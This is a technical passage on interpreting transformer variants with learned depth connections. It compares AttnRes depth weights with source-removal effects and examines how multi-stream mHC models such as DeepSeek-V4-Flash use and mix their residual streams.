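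One reason small weights can matter in DenseFormer is that its sources overlap, because each layer's output includes its input. (This explanation is derived from the update rule and is not a published finding.) Ten similar sources with weights of 0.03 act roughly like one source with a weight of 0.3. Large weights can also mislead, because they can mostly cancel. If layer 5's output is layer 4's output plus a small change $\delta$, a weight of 1 on layer 5 and −0.9 on layer 4 gives $\delta$ plus only 0.1 times layer 4's output.

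### Maps of AttnRes models

The Kimi Team mapped the depth weights, averaged over tokens, of a model with 16 attention sublayers and 16 MLPs. As in DenseFormer, sublayers mostly gave the largest weight to the output just before them. A few drew on sources further back, and those in layer 4 drew on some of the earliest. The embedding kept a noticeable weight at all depths, especially in the inputs to attention sublayers.

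MLPs concentrated their weight on recent outputs, while attention sublayers spread theirs more widely. The Kimi Team consider this consistent with attention moving information between layers and MLPs working locally. The same patterns appeared in Block AttnRes, but the weights were sharper.

These maps influenced the design of AttnRes. Su Jianlin (2026), in *Attention Residuals Memoirs*, recounts how the team noticed the heavy weight on the embedding in Full AttnRes and therefore kept the embedding as a separate source in the block version. (Su Jianlin co-authored the original AttnRes report and is not the Su who proposed low-rank AttnRes.)

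A single number can summarise how widely a reader spreads its weight. Su uses the effective number of sources,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \alpha_i \ln \alpha_i\Big),$$

which is 1 if one source gets all the weight and $k$ if $k$ sources share it equally. In half-billion-parameter models, the output step effectively used 19.0 of its 49 sources with Full AttnRes and 3.6 of 9 with Block AttnRes. With narrower keys, these numbers rose to 36.9 and 5.5, although the models predicted text better. Among the models with narrow keys, there was no consistent relationship. Widening the keys from 16 to 512 coordinates lowered the effective number from 44.6 to 29.9 and also improved the loss, but widening them further to 768 lowered it again while the loss got worse. Sharp weights are therefore not a sign that a model uses its sources well.

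The map also depends on what counts as a source. Delta Attention Residuals, by Luo and colleagues, compares a version of AttnRes that attends over running sums with a new design that attends over the changes that layers make. The largest weight in deep layers was about 0.2 with running sums and 0.6 with changes. The paper describes the weights over running sums as close to uniform, but with 25 to 30 sources, equal weights would be about 0.04, so the largest weight was still around five times that. Neighbouring running sums are also nearly copies of each other, so it makes little difference how a layer divides its weight between them.

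### What the loss comparisons add

To test which parts of AttnRes matter, the Kimi Team trained variants of the same model with the same amount of compute:

| Variant | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| DenseFormer | 1.767 |
| Ordinary transformer | 1.766 |
| AttnRes with only the last eight outputs and the embedding | 1.764 |
| AttnRes with learned weights that don't depend on the text | 1.749 |
| Block AttnRes, four sublayers per block | 1.746 |
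| Full AttnRes | 1.737 |

In the maps, most of the weight is on recent outputs and the embedding. Yet the variant with access to only these sources lost nearly all of the improvement, as did the similar DenseFormer model. Su Jianlin reports that an early attempt at such a window did even worse than the ordinary design. He thinks that a new design must be able to reproduce the equal-weighted sum of all outputs, which is already a strong baseline, and that a window can't do this.

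Loss differences of 0.001 or 0.002 mean little here. When Su trained a half-billion-parameter Block AttnRes model three times, the final losses had a standard deviation of about 0.001.

Weights that are the same for every text achieved 0.017 of the total improvement of 0.029. Making them depend on the text added the other 0.012, which a map that averages over tokens doesn't show. The Kimi Team cite DenseFormer's failure to improve on the ordinary transformer as evidence that the weights need to depend on the text. But their own variant with fixed weights did improve on it, so some other difference must matter too, such as the weights' starting values or how often the model mixes its sources. DenseFormer also worked well in its original tests, where perplexity fell from 18.61 to 17.84, equivalent to a drop of 0.042 in loss.

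To find out which sources a finished model relies on, someone has to remove them from that model.

### Removing sources from a trained model

Javadov did this with two models of 0.6 billion parameters and 28 layers. One was a Block AttnRes model with eight blocks, trained from scratch. The control was an ordinary transformer that Javadov ran through the AttnRes code with all queries set to zero and a fixed bonus of 3 in the score of the current state. Its depth weights therefore depended only on the number of sources $S$. The current state always received

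$$\frac{e^3}{S-1+e^3},$$

which is 0.95 with two sources and 0.74 with eight, and the other sources shared the rest equally.

Both models answered the same 200 prompts. Each prompt paired two to four names with values such as "red" or "falcon", and the models had to pick the value that belonged to one of the names from four candidates. The AttnRes model was right 54% of the time and the control 56%.

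Javadov divided the sources into four groups: the embedding, the current state, the most recent finished block and all older blocks. Using the mask-and-renormalise method described earlier, Javadov removed one group at a time from the attention reads, the MLP reads or both, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The table shows the results for the AttnRes model. The equal-weights column is calculated from the number of sources at each layer and is not part of the study.

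| Source | Read by | Average weight | Average if all weights were equal | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Attention | 0.195 | 0.245 | 0.13 |
| Embedding | MLPs | 0.228 | 0.245 | 6.38 |
| Current state | Attention | 0.338 | 0.245 | 2.44 |
| Current state | MLPs | 0.603 | 0.245 | 1.25 |
| Previous block | Attention | 0.099 | 0.174 | 0.02 |
| Previous block | MLPs | 0.085 | 0.174 | 0.06 |
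| Older blocks | Attention | 0.368 | 0.335 | 1.89 |
| Older blocks | MLPs | 0.083 | 0.335 | −0.19 |

In the MLP reads, the current state had almost three times as much weight as the embedding, but removing the embedding did more damage. It lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.38, compared with 1.25 for removing the current state. Assuming natural logarithms, those drops make the correct answer about 590 times and 3.5 times less likely. In the attention reads, the older blocks had the most weight, but removing the current state did more damage.

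Comparing each weight with an equal share doesn't solve the problem. The MLPs' weight on the embedding was slightly below an equal share, so it would not have drawn an analyst's attention to the embedding.

Nearly all the damage from removing the embedding came from MLPs in the first third of the model. The current state also mattered mostly there. The older blocks mattered mainly for attention in the last third, where removing them lowered the log-probability by 1.73. This fits the Kimi Team's view that attention reaches further back than MLPs do.

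Javadov concludes that the previous block has no detectable causal role, but removing it from all reads changed the model's answer on 9% of the prompts, compared with 0.5% in the control. The block therefore affects individual answers. The average log-probability and the accuracy, which was 54.5% after the removal, barely changed because the gains and losses roughly cancelled.

In the control, only the current state mattered. Removing any other group changed the log-probability by 0.02 at most. The control shows that the code can display depth weights for an ordinary model even though they reveal nothing about how the model works, because the person who loaded it chose them. Weights in an ordinary model converted to AttnRes by further training may not reveal much more. Luo and Cai (2025), in *Open Attention Residuals*, which describes the code that Javadov used, tried this with pretrained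 Qwen3 models. The weights collapsed onto the most recent layer. (The stated date of March 2025 must be a mistake, since the Kimi Team published AttnRes in March 2026.)

### Why weight and effect differ

The following calculation is a derivation, not a published finding. A source contributes $\alpha_i v_i$ to the input $h$ of one read. Removing it leaves $h - \alpha_i v_i$, apart from a rescaling that the next normalisation undoes. So only the change in direction matters to the sublayer, and its size is the angle $\varphi_i$ given by

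$$\cos\varphi_i = \frac{h\cdot(h-\alpha_i v_i)}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert h-\alpha_i v_i\rVert}.$$

Suppose a reader has three sources, two of which are identical:

| Source | Vector | Weight | Change in the input's direction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(1,0)$ | 0.6 | 31° |
| B | $(1,0)$ | 0.2 | 8° |
| C | $(0,4)$ | 0.2 | 45° |

With all three, the input is $(0.8, 0.8)$. Source C has a third of A's weight, but removing it turns the input further. One reason is size, since C is four times as long as A. Because AttnRes normalises the keys, the weight contains no information about this. (Without normalised keys, the Kimi Team's loss rose from 1.737 to 1.743.)

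The other reason is that sources can overlap in direction. B has the same weight as C, but A already supplies B's direction. If all the sources pointed the same way, removing any one of them would have no effect, whatever its weight. The embedding may be important to early MLPs because it is large, because no other source points in its direction, or both. We can't tell which from the study, because Javadov did not report the lengths of the sources or the angles between them.

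The angle doesn't show how much a source matters either, because the sublayer may ignore the direction that changed. Later layers can also make up for the loss, as they do in ordinary transformers, or the change may not affect the answer being tested. Masking captures all these effects, but only for the prompts in the test.

### Limits of the experiment

Javadov's study averaged the weights at the final token, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. It averaged the effects over all 200 prompts and apparently applied the masks at every token. These differences could explain part of the gap between weight and effect. For example, an early MLP may need the embedding to identify names and values where they first appear in the prompt, and the weights at the final token don't measure those reads. Recording the weights at every token would be an easy way to check.

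The model was also not very good at the task. The wrong candidates came from the same prompt where possible, so a model that recognised which values had appeared but couldn't match them to names would score about 36%. The AttnRes model scored 54%, so it could match some of them. But the log-probability can also fall because the model stops recognising the values or producing sensible words. After Javadov removed the embedding from all reads, accuracy was 23.5%, about chance. So the early MLPs may need the embedding for processing text in general rather than for this kind of lookup.

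Some comparisons between depths are unfair because the early layers have few sources available. The first four layers have only the embedding and the current state, so removing either leaves them with one source. Older blocks first become available in layer 9, the last layer in Javadov's early third, so that third provides almost no test of their effect.

Renormalisation shifts the removed weight onto the remaining sources, but this is harmless because the softmax denominator cancels, as shown earlier. A more serious concern is that the remaining mixture may be unlike any input the sublayer received in training, in which case part of the damage would come from the unusual input rather than the missing information. Replacing the source with its value from a prompt with different names and values would keep the input more normal and test specifically for information about the prompt.

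### Overlapping sources in the code

The code that Javadov used probably differs from the original design in a way that affects the results. In the Kimi Team's design, the current source contains only the outputs of the unfinished block. An ordinary transformer could not work if its layers received only that. Yet when Javadov removed everything except the current state from the control, its accuracy stayed at 55.5%. In the control, the current state must therefore contain the whole running sum. (This argument and the one in the next paragraph are derivations from the reported results.)

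A result from Luo and colleagues suggests the same about their version of AttnRes. When they loaded a pretrained Qwen3 model into it with all queries set to zero, the loss rose from 2.8 to 3.96. In the original design, zero queries reproduce an ordinary transformer, so the loss would not have changed. Luo and Cai also write that the sources in their Full AttnRes models differ by only one small update, which is true of successive running sums but not of separate sublayer outputs.

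Both of Javadov's models ran through the same code, so the trained model's current state probably also contains the whole running sum. If so, the previous block is an earlier version of the current state and provides little additional information, which may explain why removing it had only a small effect. In Kimi K3, a finished block's sum is the only direct record of up to 24 sublayer outputs, so removing the previous block could do much more damage.

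If the sources overlap, the result for the embedding is more surprising, because the current state would also contain the embedding. The early MLPs would still have received it after Javadov removed the separate source, but in a smaller proportion. They may work well only when the embedding is a large part of their input, or they may perform poorly on any unfamiliar mixture.

### Which conclusions survive

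The source with the largest average weight is not always the one whose removal does the most damage. This main negative result holds up fairly well. The differences in Javadov's table are too large to be noise, and DenseFormer's small weights and the deletion tests on residual networks also support it. But the size of the mismatch between weights and removal effects is uncertain, because Javadov measured them on different tokens and prompts.

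Early MLPs in other models may also use the embedding, and late attention may also use older blocks. Both are plausible, but they are only hypotheses because the evidence comes from one small model and one artificial task. The finding that the previous block doesn't matter should not be applied to K3 at all.

For K3, the angle $\varphi_i$ may be better than the weight for choosing which links to test. It accounts for a source's length and its overlap with other sources, and an analyst can calculate it for all of the roughly thousand links per token from a single run. Nobody seems to have tested whether it predicts the effect of removing a source. Javadov's model would be a good first test, because the effects of removal are already known for each group of sources, sublayer type and depth. If the angles didn't single out the embedding in the early MLPs, they would probably be of little use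 on a larger model.

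## Whether multi-stream models still behave like one residual stream

An AttnRes model calculates a weight for every source it reads, but an mHC model such as DeepSeek V4 only has small maps for reading, mixing and writing its streams. Tools built for ordinary transformers could still work on an mHC model if its streams carried nearly the same vector, or if the model relied almost entirely on one stream. The mixing rule guarantees some single-stream behaviour in every mHC model, and any further single-stream behaviour depends on training. Of the two most detailed studies, one found that a single stream dominated in small models, while the other found no dominant stream in DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

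### Two consequences of the mixing rule

Doubly stochastic mixing leaves the sum of the streams unchanged, and *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Liu, Zhang and Li, 2026) states the same for their mean. This mixing also preserves any vector that an analyst adds equally to all streams. The formulas and example below are derived from the published update rule and are not published findings.

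Let $m_l$ be the average of the $n$ streams that enter sublayer $l$, and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of $n$ ones. Averaging both sides of the update rule gives

$$m_{l+1} = m_l + \bar c_l\, v_l, \qquad \bar c_l = \tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathbf{1}^\top C_l.$$

Each output $v_l$ enters the average with a write gain $\bar c_l$, which is between 0 and 2 and varies from token to token.

If an analyst adds the same vector $r$ to every stream, a later sublayer with read weights $a_1, \dots, a_n$ receives

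$$\sum_j a_j (x_j + r) = a\Big(\sum_j \frac{a_j}{a}\,x_j + r\Big), \qquad a = \sum_j a_j,$$

where $x_j$ is stream $j$. The normalisation that follows removes the factor $a$. Each sublayer thus receives $r$ with weight one, added to its own weighted average of the streams.

For example, suppose two streams hold $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and a mixing step moves a quarter of each into the other. A sublayer then writes $(1,0)$ with gains 1.6 and 0.4. The streams become $(3.1, 0.5)$ and $(0.9, 1.5)$, and their average goes from $(1,1)$ to $(2,1)$, as the formula predicts for an average gain of 1. But a sublayer with read weights $(0.9, 0.1)$ receives $(2.88, 0.60)$, and one with weights $(0.1, 0.9)$ receives $(1.12, 1.40)$. Neither input points in the direction of the average. Adding $(0,1)$ to both streams at the start, with everything else fixed, would add exactly $(0,1)$ to both inputs.

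Both results hold only approximately in DeepSeek V4, and Liu and colleagues point out that the errors can accumulate across layers. Neither result holds in the original hyper-connections, which do not constrain the mixing.

### Sublayers do not read the average

Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of Hyper-Connections*, ran an experiment that happens to test the first result. They trained 15-billion-parameter models with four streams and replaced some of the learned maps with equal weights:

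| Read weights | Write weights | Mixing | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | – | – | 1.678 |
| Equal | Equal | Doubly stochastic | 1.678 |
| Learned | Equal | None | 1.678 |
| Equal | Learned | None | 1.676 |
| Learned | Learned | None | 1.660 |
| Learned | Learned | Doubly stochastic (mHC) | 1.659 |
| Equal | Equal | Unconstrained | 1.660 |

With equal reads and writes, doubly stochastic mixing can't help, as explained earlier, and the loss was the same as for the ordinary transformer. The loss was also the same with equal writes and no mixing, where the streams remain copies of each other and the learned read weights can only rescale the input. Unconstrained mixing can change the average of the streams, and it lowered the loss even with equal reads and writes.

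The row with equal reads and learned writes matters most for interpretability. In that model, every sublayer reads the average, which is a single residual stream with adjustable write gains. The model achieved only 0.002 of mHC's 0.019 improvement, so nearly all of mHC's benefit depends on sublayers reading something other than the average. A tool applied only to the average will capture a proper running sum, but it will miss the part of the computation that makes mHC better than an ordinary transformer.

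### What this means for attribution and steering

The average is not enough for direct logit attribution in V4, because the model combines its streams before the unembedding using the learned weights mentioned earlier. According to MindStudio's *deepseek v4 adaptation design*, the output head calculates these weights with a normalisation, a linear map and a sigmoid. Raschka reports that V4.1-Flash has no separate head and reuses weights that its last sublayer produced.

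An analyst therefore needs the full coefficient from each sublayer to the output, including the mixing in between. In the example above, an output with an average gain of 1 reaches one reader with coefficient 1.48 and the other with 0.52, so using the average gain could be wrong by about half. The full calculation needs little data. With four streams, the maps contain 24 numbers per sublayer. V4-Flash has 86 sublayers, so recording about 2,000 numbers per token, half the size of a single stream vector, is enough to calculate every coefficient exactly.

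Steering benefits more from the mixing rule. Adding the same vector to every stream is the closest counterpart of steering an ordinary model, and it requires no knowledge of the maps. It still differs from ordinary steering in two ways. The weighted averages that sublayers read can differ in length, so the same vector influences some sublayers more than others. The model also calculates its maps from the streams, so a large steering vector can change how later sublayers read, mix and write.

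### One dominant stream in small models

Alimaskina and colleagues studied how two models learn to use their streams, one with 12 layers and 120 million parameters and the other with 24 layers and 360 million. They trained the smaller one, an mHC-lite model with four streams, on about 1.3 billion tokens and took most of their measurements from it.

The mixing matrices combined the streams heavily in the earliest layers but were close to the identity matrix deeper in the model. To test whether the later mixing mattered, the team trained new models in which only every sixth layer learned its mixing matrix and the rest used the identity. Perplexity on held-out web text improved from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and hardly changed in the larger one (24.51 to 24.54). But on a different collection of web text, the larger model's perplexity worsened from 50.95 to 55.15.

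Stream 2 dominated reading and writing, and its vector grew much longer than the others in the deeper layers. The team suggests a feedback loop in which a stream that receives slightly more of the writing early on becomes longer, contributes more to later reads, and then receives more of the writing.

They also trained crosscoders on the four streams at every second layer and assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. In the earliest layers most features belonged to stream 3, and from layer 4 onwards most belonged to stream 2. A longer stream needs longer decoder vectors to represent the same feature, so unless the team rescaled the streams first, the result may partly repeat the finding about stream length. The evidence is also weaker because a feature assigned to stream 2 can be present in the other three.

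The streams start as identical copies, so nothing in the design determines which one will dominate. Alimaskina and colleagues tested whether this symmetry was part of the problem by multiplying each copy of the embedding by its own learned scales, which start close to one and add only about 3,000 parameters to the smaller model. The streams' lengths became much more even. Perplexity fell for mHC and mHC-lite at both model sizes, by 0.2 to 0.6 in three cases and by 1.8 in the fourth. In the smaller mHC-lite model, the improvement was equivalent to a 0.022 drop in loss. The standard deviation of that model's loss across five ordinary runs was about 0.001, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance.

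More streams reduced the imbalance without removing it. It was strongest with two streams, and even with 16 the model used them unevenly.

### Changing streams in DeepSeek-V4-Flash

In *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) made similar measurements on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, 43 layers and four streams. (A different Zhao ran the steering experiment described earlier.) They recorded the maps and streams at all 86 sublayers on 512 passages of web text.

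They measured how many streams a sublayer effectively uses with

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j p_j^2},$$

where $p_j$ is the share of the read or write weight that goes to stream $j$. The result is 1 if one stream gets everything and 4 if all get the same. On average, sublayers effectively read from 2.0 streams and wrote to 1.8. Within a passage, about 87% of tokens had the same top stream for reading at a given sublayer, and about 90% for writing.

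No stream dominated throughout the model. In layers 0 to 21, 32 of the 44 sublayers read most from stream 0 or 1. In layers 22 to 42, 36 of the 42 sublayers read most from stream 2 or 3. Across all layers, 38% of sublayers read mainly from one stream and wrote mainly to another.

The streams also held different vectors. They started identical, but from layer 1 onwards the average cosine similarity between them was 0.404, and it never exceeded 0.564 at any sublayer. Streams 0 and 3 were the least alike (0.288), and streams 1 and 2 the most (0.560).

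As in the small models, most of the mixing took place in the early layers, and the matrices in the later layers were close to the identity. Zhao and colleagues then changed the trained model's maps, without further training, to see how much each part mattered. The score in the table is an average over six benchmarks, and the original model scored 84.2%.

| Change | Rise in perplexity | Change in score (points) |
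|---|---|---|
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 1.9% | +0.04 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 41.4% | – |
| No mixing anywhere | 42.3% | −3.28 |
| Early mixing fixed at its average over many texts | 0.2% | −0.25 |
| Reads limited to the top three streams | 2.4% | −0.38 |
| Writes limited to the top three streams | 2.7% | −0.05 |
| Reads limited to the top two streams | 12.1% | −2.92 |
| Writes limited to the top two streams | 14.0% | −6.59 |

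Sublayers effectively used about two of the four streams, but limiting writes to two lowered the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 95.75% to 58.15%. The other two streams therefore still matter. Each sublayer can do without its least-used stream, but which stream that is varies from layer to layer, so an analyst can't leave out any one of the four throughout the model.

The result for average mixing is useful for tracing paths. Early mixing matters a lot, but it can be nearly the same for every text. An analyst making a general map of how V4-Flash's layers connect could therefore use one fixed mixing matrix per sublayer and let only the read and write weights vary.

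### Why the results differ

Despite their contrasting headline results, both studies found that individual sublayers concentrate on few streams and that mixing fades after the early layers. If the crosscoder results are correct, the small model's main stream even changed once, from stream 3 to stream 2. The studies disagree about whether one stream stays dominant through most of the model and how much the mixing matters.

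Training could explain much of the difference in how the models use their streams. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash on more than 32 trillion tokens, roughly 25,000 times as many as the small models saw. Alimaskina and colleagues found that mixing between streams grew slowly but remained weak as they increased the training data from 1.3 to 5.2 billion tokens. V4-Flash also has more layers in which to change streams, and the models differ in many other ways, including their attention and their use of experts. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

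The studies also measured different things. Zhao and colleagues compared the streams' weights and directions but did not report the lengths of the stream vectors or train crosscoders. A stream with a moderate read weight can still supply most of a sublayer's input if its vector is much longer than the others. V4-Flash could therefore draw on its streams more unevenly than its weights suggest.

The results on mixing appear to conflict because Alimaskina and colleagues trained models with most of the mixing switched off, while Zhao and colleagues switched it off in a model that was already trained. As with DenseFormer, these two tests can produce different results. The 41% rise in perplexity shows that V4-Flash relies on its early mixing, but it doesn't show that a good model needs mixing. Zhang and colleagues trained 30-billion-parameter models with and without mixing, and both reached a loss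 of 1.561.

*mHC* (2025), which introduced the design, rejected the identity matrix because it prevents streams from exchanging information. But even with the identity matrix, sublayers can move information between streams by reading from one and writing to another.

Near-identity mixing may also be left over from the start of training. *cmHC* (2026) reports that when mHC-lite models began near a different permutation, one that made the streams swap places at each step, the trained matrices stayed close to that permutation. Liu and colleagues found near-identity mixing in 0.75-billion-parameter models with three kinds of doubly stochastic mixing. They suggest that models avoid mixing because it tends to erase the differences between streams. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires training to have found that the identity works best.

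### One stream, the average or all of them

The comparison below draws on both studies, but the advice is a derivation from their results, since neither tested any of these tools.

| What the tool uses | Small models with a dominant stream | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One stream | May work after the early layers, once the analyst has identified the dominant stream | Unreliable, because the most-used stream changes with depth |
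| The average | Mostly reflects the dominant stream, because it is the longest | Reasonable for a first look and for steering, but misses differences between streams |
| All streams | Complete | Complete, and necessary if a negative result is to mean much |

A probe that follows only one stream through V4-Flash could mislead. If it read stream 0 at every layer, it might detect a fact in the first half of the layers but not in the second, even though later sublayers were reading that fact from streams 2 and 3.

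If all four streams had the same length and every pair had a cosine similarity of 0.404, their average would have a cosine similarity of 0.74 with each stream and 0.89 with the input of a sublayer that reads two streams equally. So the average resembles what a typical sublayer receives, but a feature that differs between streams could be much weaker in the average or missing from it. The real figures will vary between sublayers because the streams differ in length and similarity.

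It is practical to train a linear probe on all the streams, since V4-Flash's four streams together have 16,384 numbers per token. A sparse autoencoder on all of them needs four times as many parameters as one on a single stream. If that is too large and only one sublayer is being studied, its input is a good alternative, because it combines the streams using that sublayer's read weights.

The four residual streams in the later half of V4-Flash are not fully separate. Removing the mixing there did little harm, but small amounts of mixing add up. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each mixing matrix was from the identity, and their average for layers 22 to 42 implies that a stream takes about 1.8% of its content from the others at each sublayer. If that exchange is spread evenly over the other streams, only about a third of the original difference between them survives all 42 sublayers, though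 new outputs keep making the streams different again. In the first half, the exchange is about 9% per sublayer, enough to spread almost everything the first few layers wrote evenly across the streams.

This estimate could be wrong if the matrices mostly exchange content between particular pairs of streams, or swap streams instead of blending them. An analyst who has recorded the matrices can check by multiplying them. If the estimate is right, the average is a good guide to what late sublayers receive from the earliest ones, but not to what they receive from recent ones.

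It also suggests a logit lens for the last few layers, where an analyst could apply V4's own output head to the four intermediate streams instead of averaging them. Because little mixing remains, the reading should be close to what the model would predict if the remaining sublayers wrote nothing. Earlier layers would need the full method described above.

### Later designs

Some newer models leave out mixing between streams. According to Zhang and colleagues, Tencent's Hy4 preview uses hyper-connections with the mixing fixed at the identity. Oldenburg and colleagues also got better fine-tuning results with identity mixing, using 2, 4, 8 or 16 streams.

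Without mixing, attribution becomes simpler. The coefficient from sublayer $i$ to a later sublayer $l$ is

$$c_{i\to l} = A_l\, C_i,$$

the product of the later sublayer's read weights and the earlier one's write weights. Zhang and colleagues derive this formula and note that with four streams, the coefficient always lies between 0 and 8. An analyst no longer needs to know anything about the sublayers in between.

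The paper's own design, SimpleHC, also calculates the read and write weights for four sublayers at once, from the streams that enter the group. This was meant to reduce memory traffic, but it should also help with patching. If an analyst changes one sublayer's output, the weights for the rest of that group stay the same, so the change can't affect routing until the next group. This benefit for patching is inferred from the design and is not a finding of the paper. SimpleHC matched mHC's loss at 30 billion parameters.

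Other researchers want more mixing. Liu and colleagues allow negative entries in the mixing matrix while keeping every row and column sum at one. The average of the streams therefore still follows an ordinary residual update, and a vector added to all streams still passes through unchanged, but an earlier output can now reach a later sublayer with a negative coefficient. *cmHC* forces some mixing by blending each matrix with one that averages the streams. Strong blending made the streams nearly identical, so the final design blends moderately and only in the early layers. The team tested it in models with up to 300 billion parameters. Making the streams more alike should make their average a better substitute for the full set.

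Training can also make streams specialize. In *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a text encoder to search both by matching words and by matching meaning. They assigned two of the model's four streams to each kind of search by letting each output read only its own pair. The average search score was 0.453, up from 0.441 when both outputs read all four streams. With the mixing between streams fixed at the identity, the score still rose, from 0.442 to 0.455, so the gain came from how the sublayers read and wrote the streams.

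The four streams remained similar through most of the network and separated only in the last layers, where the two streams for the same kind of search had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 and streams for different kinds had about 0.26. In such a model, the analyst knows what each pair of streams is for before running any interpretability tool. Near the output, one vector per pair would probably be enough, but averaging all four streams would blend the two kinds of search that the model separates there.
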